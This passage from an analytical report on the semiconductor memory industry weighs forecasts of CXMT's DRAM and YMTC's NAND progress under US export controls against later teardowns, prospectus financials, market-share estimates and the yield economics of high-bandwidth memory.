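Nomura and Counterpoint disagree about CXMT's share, and much of the disagreement may come from different expectations for the rest of the market. Morgan Stanley expects CXMT's bit shipments to grow 40% a year from 2025 to 2028, or about 2.7-fold in total. Starting from 9% of the market, that growth would give CXMT 18% in 2028 if world shipments grew 11% a year, but only 11% if they grew 31% a year. So the same forecast of CXMT's output could produce either Nomura's share or Counterpoint's. But world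 growth of 31% a year would be very fast. The expansion SemiAnalysis expects from the four largest makers would add about 13% more wafers a year, and the rest would have to come from more bits per wafer. Counterpoint therefore probably expects CXMT's output to grow more slowly than Morgan Stanley does.

The same expansion figures give the best argument for caution. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will account for about 45% of the capacity that the four makers add in 2026, when Samsung and Micron are adding little. In 2028, with all three rivals building heavily, its share of new capacity falls to about 20%. That is close to the share of total capacity it would already hold, so it would gain little. Wang and colleagues put CXMT at about 17% of world capacity in both 2027 and 2028. CXMT has gained share partly because its rivals were slow to expand, which would no longer be true under these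 estimates.

CXMT's own target is higher. Shilov (2026), in *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030*, reported that the company aims for 30% by that year and that access to advanced chipmaking tools is the main obstacle. This target is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's account, in which CXMT plans to double its capacity from 320,000 wafers a month in July 2026 to about 640,000 by 2030, and to triple it by 2035. Citrini forecasts 950,000 wafers a month in 2030, close to the tripled figure five years early, but even that would be at most 23% of world capacity, based on Citrini's 2030 figures for the other producers and assuming Micron adds nothing after 2026. To reach 30% of bits, CXMT would then need to get more memory from each wafer than its competitors do, and it currently gets less.

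Counterpoint's base case leaves CXMT at 11% of bits in 2028, below the 15% market share it treats as the minimum for long-term survival. It bases that minimum on Taiwan's DRAM makers, which fell below 15% in 2008, could not pay for their next plants and shrank to about 3%. The comparison is weaker than it looks because those firms declined for lack of money, while CXMT raised 66.6 billion yuan in its share sale and made a net profit of 54.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Those profits depend on very high memory prices, so the comparison may become somewhat stronger if prices fall before the new plants are finished.

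The cautious forecasters expect CXMT to be running about 420,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and about 500,000 at the end of 2028, with 11 or 12% of world bits. If its bit share is 15% or more at the end of 2028, they will have underestimated CXMT. If the share is still around 9% with the planned capacity in place, the likely reason is poor yields or old technology. If capacity is well below 420,000 at the end of 2027, CXMT probably could not get the machines it needed. Counterpoint names renewed attention from the US Commerce Department as one of the main risks to CXMT's equipment purchases.

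Counterpoint's forecast also implies that CXMT will make no lasting gain in revenue share. It puts that share at 9% in 2028, the same as in the third quarter of 2026 and down from 10% in the second. *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) reported Counterpoint's view that the share could fall further as Samsung and SK Hynix sell more of the newest high-bandwidth memory. A revenue share of 12% or 13% in 2028 would contradict Counterpoint's revenue forecast even if its forecast for bits proved correct.

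A technology gap of three to four years means that in 2028 CXMT should be selling the equivalent of what the leaders first sold in 2024 or 2025. Counterpoint's analysts think CXMT could do better by being first to adopt new designs, such as upright transistors and wafers bonded on top of one another. It has to try these designs because it lacks advanced lithography, while its rivals may put them off to protect their returns on equipment they already own. CXMT says it has validated prototypes with a more compact cell layout, known as 4F2, and plans to send customers samples of server modules that use it by the end of 2026. Selling such chips in volume before Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron does would be the clearest evidence against a lasting gap.

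## What YMTC has shipped in NAND since 2022

TrendForce's December 2022 claim that YMTC's technology would stagnate is the easiest part of its forecast to test, because YMTC's chips are on sale and outsiders can take them apart. TechInsights buys finished products, opens the memory package, measures the chip and counts its layers in cross-section under an electron microscope. A teardown proves that YMTC made and sold a given chip and gives its bit density directly, but it doesn't show how many YMTC made or at what yield. Evidence about volume comes from YMTC's parent company's accounts and from market estimates, which are less certain.

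### The chips, from 232 layers to 267

YMTC announced its 232-layer generation, Xtacking 3.0, in August 2022. That November, TechInsights found the chip in a two-terabyte solid-state drive sold under the HikSemi brand. *YMTC 232L Xtacking3.0* (Choe, 2023), written for TechInsights in December 2022, reported a measured density of 15.03 gigabits per square millimetre, about 77% higher than YMTC's 128-layer chip and above the 14.6 of Micron's 232-layer chip. Samsung was sending out samples of a 236-layer chip, SK Hynix was still developing a 238-layer chip, and Kioxia was mass-producing 112-layer chips. YMTC was therefore level with the leaders or slightly ahead when TrendForce predicted stagnation.

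Micron announced a chip with more than 200 layers before YMTC did, but YMTC's was the first that TechInsights managed to buy in a finished drive, probably by a few months at most. TechInsights' *YMTC's Xtacking 3.0, first to 200+ layers* (2022) credited YMTC with the first such chip on the market. Micron had announced volume production of its 232-layer chip in July 2022, before YMTC's announcement. Choe puts Micron's announcement in August but agrees that it came first. By December, according to Choe, Micron had just begun shipping 232-layer drives for PCs, and TechInsights had one by early March 2023. YMTC's parent now claims only to be among the first in the world above 200 layers, according to *长存控股闯关IPO*, an article on its share-sale prospectus in the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志.

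In the same article, TechInsights wrote that YMTC would become the uncontested NAND leader before 2030 if the past were a guide, but added in the next sentence that it would be "almost impossible for YMTC to continue the pace". TechInsights argued that development costs multiply with each generation, that YMTC's revenue could not cover them, and that sanctions on equipment would significantly slow the company. The article is better scored as a forecast of slower progress than as a forecast of leadership.

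In 2023 YMTC seemed to have sped up. NAND cells usually store three bits each. Storing four gives more capacity but makes the memory slower and less durable. TechInsights' *China Does It Again* (2023) described a four-bit, 232-layer chip from a drive launched that July by ZhiTai, YMTC's consumer brand. At 19.8 gigabits per square millimetre, it was the densest NAND then on sale. Micron and Solidigm were still developing four-bit chips of that generation, and Samsung had decided not to make them on its 236-layer process.

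Most of that gain came from storing a fourth bit per cell. Multiplying the three-bit chip's density by four-thirds gives 20.0, almost exactly what TechInsights measured. The 2023 chip is good evidence that YMTC kept making and improving 232-layer products after the US put it on the Entity List, but not that it could develop a new manufacturing generation under sanctions.

In early 2025, TechInsights' *China Enters 2025 with Big Memory Breakthroughs* reported the first chip on sale from YMTC's next generation, Xtacking 4.x, in a ZhiTai TiPro9000 drive. The chip stored three bits per cell and held more than 20 gigabits per square millimetre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker ships record-breakers*.

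| TechInsights' finding | YMTC's chip | Density (gigabits per mm²) | Rivals at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 232 layers, three bits per cell | 15.03 | Micron: 232 layers, 14.6. Samsung: samples at 236 layers |
| 2023 | 232 layers, four bits per cell | 19.8 | Micron and Solidigm: four-bit chips of the same generation in development |
| Early 2025 | 294 layers in total, three bits per cell | Over 20 | Micron: 276 layers, 21.0. SK Hynix: 321 layers, 20, due in the first half of 2025. Samsung: about 290 layers, 17. Kioxia: 218 layers, about 22.9 with four bits per cell |

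The 294 layers include some that hold no data. Tom's Hardware expected only 232 to be active, which is probably too low. In the four earlier generations that Choe measured, the active share of the stack rose from 82% to 88%, 91% and 92%. With 232 active layers, it would have fallen to 79%.

In August 2026, China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* cited Counterpoint as saying that YMTC was mass-producing 267-layer chips on Xtacking 4.0. This figure fits much better, since 267 is 91% of 294. The 267-layer chip may therefore be the same one that TechInsights bought in early 2025, in which case YMTC has not been shown to sell a newer generation since.

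YMTC kept improving its NAND after 2022, but more slowly. The density of its three-bit chips rose by about a third between late 2022 and early 2025, or roughly 14% a year, about half the industry's long-run rate of 30%. Micron's density rose 44% between the equivalent two generations. YMTC went from 3% denser than Micron to slightly less dense, while matching SK Hynix's density with fewer layers. Sanctions may explain some of the slowdown, but Micron also fell short of the 30% rate without facing sanctions.

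YMTC is further behind on layer count. Counterpoint reported that YMTC was developing chips with more than 300 layers, and 华尔街见闻's *全球第三，中国第一！科创板又一巨型IPO获受理* (2026), a summary of the prospectus, lists its sixth-generation NAND as still in development. SK Hynix's 321-layer chip was due to ship by mid-2025. If it shipped on time, YMTC was at least a year behind on this measure in August 2026.

### The loss of 2023 and the profits since

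YMTC's finances were not public until August 2026, when its parent published accounts from 2023 onwards. *YMTC parent seeks 33 billion yuan in Shanghai IPO after profit surge* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives the main figures for the whole group, which earned about 96% of its revenue from NAND in early 2026.

| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18.74 | −19.18 |
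| 2024 | 45.20 | 6.77 |
| 2025 | 63.18 | 14.21 |
| January to March 2026 | 47.04 | 33.38 |

In 2023 the group's loss exceeded its sales. Its gross margin on NAND, the share of sales left after the direct cost of making the chips, was about 1%. It also wrote down its inventory by 11.35 billion yuan, nearly 60% of the loss, because YMTC held a large stock of chips worth less than they had cost to make. NAND prices had collapsed everywhere, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the damage came from sanctions and how much from the slump.

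YMTC made its first annual profit in 2024, with a gross margin of 32.5%, according to TrendForce's *YMTC Eyes Record RMB 33B STAR Market IPO Fundraising* (2026). That profit probably makes the year look better than it was. If YMTC sold much of its 2023 inventory in 2024, write-downs taken in 2023 would have lowered the recorded cost of those sales and raised the 2024 profit. Over 2023 and 2024 combined, the company lost 12.4 billion yuan.

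The 2025 result is a clearer test of whether YMTC can make NAND at a competitive cost, because most of the old stock should have gone by then. YMTC's gross margin that year was 35.3%.

YMTC's results for the first quarter of 2026 say little about its own progress, because higher prices caused nearly all of the revenue growth. Revenue was almost three times that of an average quarter in 2025. The average NAND price was 173% above the 2025 average, according to *日赚3.7亿、募资330亿碾压长鑫！长江存储IPO招股书里的“冰与火”* (雅萱, 2026). Assuming YMTC's parent measures price by capacity, the volume sold was only about a tenth higher than in an average quarter of 2025. The cost per unit fell by 9%, a small improvement compared with the price rise.

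Some Chinese coverage compared YMTC's 78.7% gross margin on NAND with 79.3% at SK Hynix and 74.4% at Micron. The SK Hynix and Micron figures are for whole companies that also sell DRAM and high-bandwidth memory, so the comparison doesn't show that YMTC's NAND costs have matched theirs.

### Capacity, and how much of the growth came from it

YMTC's existing plants can't produce much more NAND. They ran at 98% of capacity in the first quarter of 2026, 财经杂志 reported, and Caixin Global similarly reported full use in August. YMTC's roughly 160,000 wafers a month are about 50% more than the 105,000 TrendForce estimated for 2022.

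More wafers account for only part of YMTC's growth. It held about 5 or 6% of the NAND market in December 2022, and Counterpoint's lowest estimate for the second quarter of 2026 is 14% of bits. Even if the world had shipped no more NAND in 2026 than in 2022, YMTC's output would have had to rise at least 2.3-fold. With 50% more wafers, each wafer must also have yielded at least 50% more bits. This is also a reason, independent of the teardowns, to think that the newer chips are in volume production and not just in a few retail drives.

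From 2023 to March 2026, YMTC spent 96.4 billion yuan on plants, equipment and other long-term assets, equal to 55% of its revenue over the period. Its workforce was fairly small. 华尔街见闻 reports that the group had 4,704 research staff at the end of 2025, about 30.7% of its employees, which implies a total of about 15,300. Micron and SK Hynix each had more than 30,000 in IC Insights' 2019 comparison. Those two also make DRAM, so the difference in NAND staff is smaller than the difference in totals, but YMTC did not need tens of thousands of experienced staff to mass-produce a current generation of NAND.

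The 160,000 figure leaves out the third plant that YMTC is adding in Wuhan, and the planned share sale is not meant to pay for that plant. Of the 33 billion yuan, 20.8 billion would go to upgrading existing production lines and 12.2 billion to research, all on the present site. The money would therefore mostly increase the number of bits per wafer. YMTC has not yet raised it. By 4 September 2026 the application had reached the Shanghai exchange's questioning stage, according to 凤凰网科技's *长江存储科创板IPO审核状态变更为“已问询”，距受理仅9个工作日* (2026).

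### Market share in the second quarter of 2026

Counterpoint has published two estimates of YMTC's share of NAND bits for the same quarter. The earlier, 14%, dates from 12 August 2026, according to China Economic Review's *China's YMTC takes place among global top three flash-memory suppliers* (2026). The later, 16.5%, appeared in mid-October in 권's *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위* (2026). Both put YMTC third, behind Samsung and SK Hynix. With the higher figure, YMTC would be second if SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm were counted separately.

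Counterpoint has not explained the change, but it may have been responding to the prospectus that YMTC's parent published on 21 August, between the two estimates. Outsiders had been using figures that were much too low. The day before the prospectus came out, China Daily reported first-quarter revenue of more than 20 billion yuan, less than half of the actual 47 billion. If Counterpoint left its estimates for the other companies unchanged, it must have raised its estimate of YMTC's shipments by about 21% to move YMTC's share from 14% to 16.5%.

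The higher figure also fits better with revenue. *中 YMTC 낸드 성장세 거세...日 키옥시아 따라잡고 삼성·하닉 추격* (권, 2026) reports that in early September Counterpoint put YMTC at 14% of the market, tied with Kioxia for fourth place. The context makes clear that this is a share of revenue. If YMTC had also shipped 14% of the bits, its average price per bit would have matched the world average, which is hard to believe of a company that sells mainly to makers of consumer devices. With 16.5% of the bits, its average price would be about 15% below the world average. The third-quarter estimate of 16% of bits also supports the higher figure.

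The revenue ranking shifts because several firms have similar shares. YMTC's parent calculated from TrendForce data that YMTC ranked third by both sales and shipments in the first quarter of 2026. Counterpoint put YMTC's revenue share at 14% that quarter, up from 9% a year earlier. In the second quarter, Micron's share rose from 13% to 15% because it sold more high-priced products, and YMTC fell to fourth or fifth with its share unchanged.

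### Who buys the chips

YMTC is weak in the expensive part of the market, storage for data centres. In the first quarter of 2026 it earned 51% of its revenue from memory chips sold as components, 36% from storage for phones and other smart devices, and 10% from solid-state drives. Data centres mostly buy drives, so YMTC's direct sales to them were at most a tenth of revenue, and probably much less because that tenth includes consumer drives. Other companies may also build some of YMTC's chips into data-centre drives. Counterpoint estimated that almost none of YMTC's revenue was server-related in 2024 and forecast that the share would reach about 39% by 2028.

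It also depends on a few customers. Its five largest, which 财经杂志 describes as mainly Chinese firms, have provided between 52% and 65% of revenue in each period since 2023. The magazine adds that YMTC has entered the supply chains of some leading international companies but that geopolitics is limiting its sales abroad, which the parent also acknowledged in its prospectus. Apple would have been the obvious large foreign customer, and TechInsights listed the lost chance to supply iPhones sold in China among the effects of the sanctions.

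So far YMTC has not needed foreign buyers, but it may soon. Yole estimated in 2023 that Chinese companies bought a little over 30% of the global makers' memory. If that is roughly China's share of NAND demand today, and YMTC sells almost entirely in China, then its 16.5% of world bits is already about half of the Chinese market. YMTC's long-term target of 20% of the world market would be around two-thirds of the Chinese market. To reach that target without foreign customers, YMTC would have to take about a quarter of the share that Samsung and the others still hold in China.

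### How TrendForce's forecast scored

The 7% fall in output that TrendForce predicted for 2023 is still the hardest part to score, because the parent's accounts begin that year and give no 2022 figure for comparison. Market share offers an indirect check. If YMTC's output had fallen 7% while world NAND output grew about 20%, as TrendForce expected, YMTC's share would have shrunk from 5 or 6% to between 3.9% and 4.6%. Yet by the first quarter of 2025, it had 9% of NAND revenue and probably at least as large a share of bits.

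YMTC would have had to double its share in little more than a year, which is possible because moving from 128 layers to 232 yields about 77% more bits per wafer. A smaller dip in 2023, or none, is more plausible. The inventory write-down also suggests that YMTC struggled more that year to sell chips at a decent price than to make them.

| TrendForce's forecast, December 2022 | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
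| Difficulty raising yields at 128 and 232 layers | YMTC's yields are not public; its gross margin was 35% in 2025 | Unknown for 2023, doubtful after that |
| Output in bits falls 7% in 2023 | No comparable figure for 2022 | Unresolved, probably too low |
| YMTC's technology stagnates while rivals pass 200 layers and approach 300 | Rivals did so; YMTC had a denser generation on sale by early 2025 | Right about rivals, wrong about YMTC |
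| Costs become uncompetitive and share shrinks | Share more than doubled; costs relative to rivals are unclear | Wrong on share |
| Sales confined to mainland China | Mostly true, with some international customers | Largely right |
| Risk of leaving 3D NAND by 2024 | First annual profit in 2024 | Did not happen |

The exit warning was a little more reasonable than the last row suggests. In 2023 YMTC lost more than its revenue, held a large amount of devalued inventory and had just lost its best prospect of a large foreign customer. Many companies in that position would have closed lines or sold out. But TrendForce expected the pressure to come from missing equipment and falling behind on technology, and judging by the accounts, the collapse in prices mattered at least as much. YMTC's owners were also willing to cover a bad year. The roughly $7 billion from state-backed investors had arrived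 by early March 2023, less than three months after the warning.

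## What CXMT has shipped in DRAM since 2022

In October 2022, TrendForce forecast that the American rules would "greatly restrict or delay" Chinese DRAM. This was vaguer than its YMTC forecast two months later, but both parts can still be tested. CXMT's published accounts begin in 2022, a year earlier than those of YMTC's parent, so we can estimate how fast CXMT's output grew in the first year under the rules. TechInsights has also measured one of CXMT's newer chips, which helps show whether the company crossed the 18 nm threshold.

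### The products, from DDR4 to LPDDR5X

CXMT's first DRAM, an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, came in September 2019, about a year later than the company had planned. CXMT says it has since skipped generations in development. By the end of 2025 it had mass-produced chips on four generations of process technology.

CXMT earned more from phone memory (LPDDR) than from PC memory (DDR) for most of this period. LPDDR brought in 79% of its main revenue in 2022 and 83% in 2024, while DDR brought in 18% and 13%. Dates for its first LPDDR5 chips vary, but the earliest firm one is CXMT's own announcement in November 2023. That date marks when it offered the chips, not when it sold them in volume. Samsung had announced mass production of a 12-gigabit LPDDR5 chip in July 2019, so CXMT was more than four years behind. Xiaomi and Transsion have since used CXMT's LPDDR5 and the faster LPDDR5X in phones. More companies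 have bought the older LPDDR4X, including OPPO, vivo and Lenovo.

At the end of 2024, CXMT stopped making DDR4 under its own name. Soon afterwards, TechInsights found that a memory module on retail sale contained the 16-gigabit DDR5 chip described earlier.

Later in 2025 the trade press reported that CXMT had postponed volume production of DDR5 until the end of the year. That is hard to accept in full given CXMT's accounts. Its DDR sales were 4.2 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, against 3.2 billion in the whole of 2024, and by then it was making no DDR4 of its own. Some of the sales could have been leftover DDR4, since CXMT entered the year with 21 billion yuan of materials, unfinished wafers and chips in stock. But it also listed DDR5 server modules of 64 gigabytes and above as in mass production by 30 June 2025. I think CXMT was already selling DDR5 in moderate quantities and had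 delayed only the larger increase in production, though this would be wrong if most of that half-year's sales came from old stock.

The same table, which CXMT compiled from public information, compares CXMT with Nanya, a Taiwanese DRAM maker founded in 1995 that faces no such export controls. In mid-2025, Nanya was still developing every size of DDR5 module, while CXMT had most sizes in production, though not PC modules above 16 gigabytes. So CXMT had overtaken the next-largest established maker, though it still trailed the top three.

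In November 2025 CXMT showed DDR5 chips that run at up to 8,000 megabits per second on each data line, and LPDDR5X chips that run at up to 10,667. The prospectus a month later listed DDR5 modules starting at 5,600, so the 8,000 figure is weak evidence of what most customers were buying.

Press reports also gave 2026 as CXMT's target for LPDDR6, the next memory standard for phones. JEDEC, which sets memory standards, published it only in July 2025. If CXMT sells LPDDR6 chips in 2026, it will be only months behind the leaders on that product.

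### Which side of the 18 nm line

CXMT has passed the threshold set by the 2022 rules, since TechInsights put its DDR5 chip at 16 nm. The process is also past the pilot stage. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues expected most of CXMT's output that year to come from its fourth generation, which they match to the leaders' 1z node.

Simple geometry offers a partial check on the 16 nm figure. A DRAM cell sits where a word line, which selects a row of cells, crosses a bit line, which carries the data out. In the layout that CXMT and the three leaders use, the cell measures about 2F by 3F, where F is the feature size, so its area is 6F²:

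- at F = 18 nm, the area is 6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres;
- at F = 16 nm, it is 6 × 16² = 1,536 square nanometres;
- the reduction is 1 − (16/18)² = 21%.

TechInsights reported that the cell was about 20% smaller than in CXMT's previous generation. Starting from F = 18 nm, a 20% reduction in cell area gives F = 16.1 nm, which agrees well.

The check only covers the step between two generations, though, and going from 20 nm to 18 nm would shrink the cell by nearly the same amount, 19%. The evidence for the absolute size is TechInsights' measurements and the match with 1z.

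The formula also explains CXMT's interest in the more compact 4F² cell. At F = 16 nm, a 4F² cell takes up 1,024 square nanometres, about the same as a 6F² cell at 13 nm. If CXMT could make the vertical transistors the design needs, it would gain roughly two generations of shrinkage without printing finer lines.

CXMT's lag behind the leading DRAM makers is longer when measured by process node than by product. TechInsights estimated a three-year lag for 16-gigabit DDR5. But the leaders began 1z production in 2019, more than five years before TechInsights found CXMT's equivalent. Wang and colleagues match CXMT's fifth generation to 1a, which Micron began shipping in January 2021. DigiTimes reported CXMT's fifth generation entering mass production in September 2026, also more than five years later.

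The two measures differ because DDR5 arrived about two years after 1z, so CXMT could match the leaders' first DDR5 chips with a process the leaders had already been running for some time. The node gap is the better guide to cost because the node determines how many chips fit on a wafer, and on these dates the gap has not narrowed.

### The trouble with high-k metal gates

Every DRAM chip has control circuits around its memory cells to read, amplify and transmit the data. The speed of these circuits depends on ordinary transistors, each switched by a gate on a thin layer of insulation. A thinner layer gives the gate more control over the current, so the transistor switches faster, but below a certain thickness electrons leak through the insulation.

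High-k materials hold more charge than silicon dioxide at the same thickness, so the layer can be thick enough to block leakage and still behave electrically like a thin one. The equivalent thickness of silicon dioxide is t × 3.9/k, where t is the layer's real thickness and 3.9 and k are the dielectric constants of silicon dioxide and the new material. With k = 20, a 3 nm layer works like about 0.6 nm of silicon dioxide. The usual silicon gate interacts badly with these materials, so makers replace it with metal.

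DRAM manufacturers usually build the capacitors after the transistors, at temperatures that can damage the new gate layers. A fault in the control circuits can also ruin a chip whose cells all work. This is why gate problems could lead Counterpoint, in May 2025, to cut its forecast of CXMT's total output that year by 29%.

CXMT can probably make the new gates well enough to sell chips. Data rates of 8,000 and 10,667 would be very hard to reach with conventional gates, and Wang and colleagues think production on the fourth generation has become more stable. This doesn't prove that CXMT can make such chips cheaply, since a company can advertise the speed of its best parts. A teardown of one of the 10,667 chips would show whether it has the new gates, but only yield data would show whether CXMT has mastered them.

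### How much more memory CXMT sold

CXMT's accounts give the revenue from its main DRAM products and the yearly change in their average price. Dividing the change in revenue by the change in price gives the change in volume, assuming CXMT calculates the average price per unit of memory capacity.

| Year | DDR and LPDDR sales (billion yuan) | Change in average price | Implied change in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
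| 2022 | 7.9 | not given | not given |
| 2023 | 8.6 | −44% | +93% |
| 2024 | 23.0 | +55% | +73% |

CXMT therefore sold about 3.3 times as much memory in 2024 as in 2022. TrendForce's forecast of great restriction was wrong about volume in those two years, although CXMT had hurried to buy machines before the rules and may have relied partly on those machines. "Delay" is harder to rule out, because nobody can know how soon CXMT would have reached 16 nm without the rules.

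After mid-2025, CXMT's volume grew more slowly, and most of its revenue growth came from higher prices. *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储*, by 王 (2026), gives first-quarter 2026 revenue of 50.8 billion yuan, up 719% on a year earlier. That figure and the half-year accounts imply revenue of about 9.2 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2025, so quarterly revenue rose 5.5-fold in nine months. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT's average price rose by 63%, 68% and 57% in those three quarters, or 4.3-fold in total, which implies that volume rose by only about 28%.

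Price also explains why CXMT's share of world sales nearly doubled in half a year, from 3.97% in the second quarter of 2025 to 7.67% in the fourth, on Omdia's data. Estimates of its share of bits in 2025 run from about 6% to 9%. Together with its 3.97% of sales, they imply that its average price in the second quarter was about 45% to 65% of the world average. By early 2026 buyers were short of ordinary memory, and Wang and colleagues report that CXMT was charging only 5 to 10% less than the three leaders.

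### Losses, then very large profits

| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit for CXMT's own shareholders (billion yuan) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8.3 | −8.3 | −3.7% |
| 2023 | 9.1 | −16.3 | −2.2% |
| 2024 | 24.2 | −7.1 | 5.0% |
| January to June 2025 | 15.4 | −2.3 | 12.7% |
| 2025 | about 62 | 1.9 | 37.8% |
| January to March 2026 | 50.8 | 24.8 | over 70% |

The figures up to June 2025 come from the prospectus, where the margins are for the main business. The full-year 2025 figures and the last margin come from Wang and colleagues.

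In 2023, depreciation on CXMT's plants and equipment came to 10.6 billion yuan, more than its entire revenue. In a reply to the Shanghai exchange, CXMT disclosed that its directors split in May 2023 over extra borrowing for its Beijing subsidiary. The director nominated by a Hefei city company voted against it because of the effect on the group's debt ratio.

Wang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give far worse gross margins than the prospectus for the early years, −113% for 2023 and −4.7% for 2024. The difference probably comes from inventory write-downs, which lower the recorded cost of later sales, as they probably did at YMTC. CXMT began 2023 with 2.5 billion yuan of write-down provisions, added 11.5 billion and ended with 3.4 billion, so it must have used up about 10.6 billion. Adding that back to the cost of sales gives a gross margin of about −119% for 2023. The same calculation gives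 −6% for 2024, and both results are close to SemiAnalysis's figures.

CXMT's adjusted margin was about +4% in the first half of 2025, so by then it was just covering the cost of making its chips, before prices rose steeply later that year. This is probably the fairest of these figures for judging how competitive CXMT was in an ordinary market.

CXMT did not foresee the boom. In December 2025 it expected to become profitable in 2026 or 2027 and forecast a 2025 loss of 0.6 to 1.6 billion yuan for its own shareholders. It instead made them a profit of 1.9 billion yuan. The whole group earned 7.1 billion yuan, but most of that belonged to outside investors, because CXMT controls two of its main plant companies while holding less than a third of the economic interest in each.

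박 reported that CXMT's revenue had reached 118.7 billion yuan by the third quarter of 2026, with a gross margin of 89.5%. That revenue is about $17 billion of a world market of roughly $200 billion, consistent with Counterpoint's 9% share figure for CXMT. The high margin mainly reflects the shortage. World DRAM shipments grew only about 4% that quarter.

### Cost per bit and yield

Using a model, Wang and colleagues estimate that each bit of DDR5 cost CXMT over 30% more to make than it cost the three leaders in early 2026. Capacity estimates also suggest that CXMT's costs were higher. If CXMT had 11 to 13% of the world's DRAM wafers in 2025 but only 9% of the bits, it got 20 to 34% fewer bits from each wafer than other makers did. At the same cost per wafer, each bit would cost 25 to 50% more. The true gap in ordinary DRAM may be wider, because the leaders use many of their wafers for high-bandwidth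 memory, which yields fewer bits per wafer.

CXMT's higher costs come partly from its older node and probably also from lower yield. Idle machines are not the cause, since its plants ran at 95% of capacity in the first half of 2025. Wang and colleagues put the normal yield for a mature 1z process at 85 to 90% and suspect that CXMT is still below that, partly because its margins were so low in 2024 and 2025. Yield alone would explain a 30% cost gap only if CXMT's yield were about 69% and the leaders' were 90%. If CXMT's yield were 80%, the difference would account for 12 or 13 points, and the older node and other costs would have to explain the rest.

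Staff experience may matter too. CXMT had 15,300 employees in mid-2025, up from 8,300 at the end of 2022. Almost two-thirds were 30 or younger, and only 6% were over 40. CXMT has made a current type of chip without the large, experienced staff that IC Insights thought necessary. But its young workforce and below-norm yield are consistent with a weaker version of that argument.

The cost gap does little harm while prices are this high. With costs 30% above the leaders' and the same selling price, CXMT breaks even when the leaders' gross margin is 23%. If prices fell until the leaders' margin was 10%, CXMT would lose 17% on each sale before research spending.

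## Whether the progress carries over to high-bandwidth memory

CXMT has been slow to move into HBM, even though HBM stacks are made of DRAM dies and its DRAM output has grown fast. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT was using only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM, less than 2%. By September 2026 the leaders were mass-producing HBM4, while CXMT had just begun risk production (small-scale manufacture before a process is ready for volume) of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

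### From DRAM wafer to finished stack

Making HBM takes six main steps:

1. The maker prints DRAM dies designed for HBM. These are three or four times larger than ordinary DDR5 or LPDDR5 dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*.
2. It etches narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with metal. These through-silicon vias will carry signals up and down the stack. Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, gives their width as 3 to 5 micrometres and their depth as less than 100.
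3. It tests the dies while they are still on the wafer, so that it can discard the bad ones.
4. It grinds the wafer thin from the back, until the vias come through, and cuts it into dies.
5. It stacks the good dies, usually eight or twelve, on a base die that passes signals between the stack and the processor, and bonds them together.
6. It tests the finished stack. One bonding fault can ruin the whole stack, including the good dies in it.

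The first three steps are the front end and the rest are the back end. Wang and colleagues model CXMT's eight-high HBM3 with a front-end yield of 35% and a back-end yield of 70%:

overall yield = 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245, or about 25%.

Of every 100 dies that CXMT prints, 35 pass the test and about 25 end up in a working stack, so each working stack uses about 33 printed dies. Without the test in step 3, the chance that all eight dies in a stack were good would be only about 0.02% (0.35⁸).

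A back-end yield of 70% means that each of the eight layers bonds correctly about 95.6% of the time, if all have the same chance. At that rate, a twelve-high stack would bond correctly only 59% of the time, and the overall yield would fall to about 20%. The actual yields would probably be lower, since Wang and colleagues expect cracking and warping to get worse in taller stacks.

Die size explains much of the poor front-end yield. If defects fall at random, a die three times the usual size is about as likely to work as three ordinary dies are to all work. If ordinary dies yield 80%, dies three times the size yield 51% (0.8³) and dies four times the size yield 41%. If ordinary dies yield 90%, the figures are 73% and 66%. A ten-point gap in ordinary DRAM therefore becomes a gap of 22 to 25 points in HBM dies, before any stacking. A front-end HBM yield of 35% corresponds to an ordinary yield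 of 70% to 77%. These estimates are rough, because makers can repair some faulty dies with spare cells and HBM also has stricter requirements for each cell.

In Wang and colleagues' model, low die yield reduces CXMT's overall yield more than stacking does, although they call stacking the major obstacle. Raising die yield to 80% with stacking yield unchanged would give an overall yield of 56%, while raising stacking yield to 95% with die yield unchanged would give only 33%. Progress in ordinary DRAM should therefore help with HBM, but CXMT needs ordinary DRAM yields close to the leaders' before the benefit is large.

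Stacking dies still takes time to learn. Samsung and Micron press dies into place one at a time, using heat and an insulating film. SK Hynix melts all the joints at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. Its method is faster and carries heat away better, but does less to stop thin dies from warping. Zakaria wrote that CXMT was reportedly adopting SK Hynix's method, though Wang and colleagues consider this debatable. SK Hynix has an exclusive deal with the Japanese firm Namics for its compound, so CXMT would need a different supplier and probably years of joint work to get high yields.

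### What CXMT has produced

In August 2024, TrendForce's *ChangXin Memory Technologies in China Has Reportedly Begun Mass Production of HBM2* reported a claim that CXMT had started mass-producing HBM2 about two years early. Nikkei had earlier estimated that this would take one to two years. The claim was probably premature, because a later TrendForce item, citing the Chinese site MyDrivers, reported that CXMT started buying HBM2 equipment only in the third quarter of 2024 and expected low-volume production by mid-2025.

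CXMT did worse with HBM3. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported in October 2025 that CXMT had sent 16 nm HBM3 samples to Huawei and planned mass production in 2026. By spring 2026, the target had slipped from the first half of the year to the second. Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, citing ZDNet Korea, reported that the chip was still in testing and CXMT had placed no orders for mass production. In June, Wang and colleagues thought it increasingly likely that CXMT would skip HBM3 and go straight to HBM3E, because customers wanted more competitive memory for 2027.

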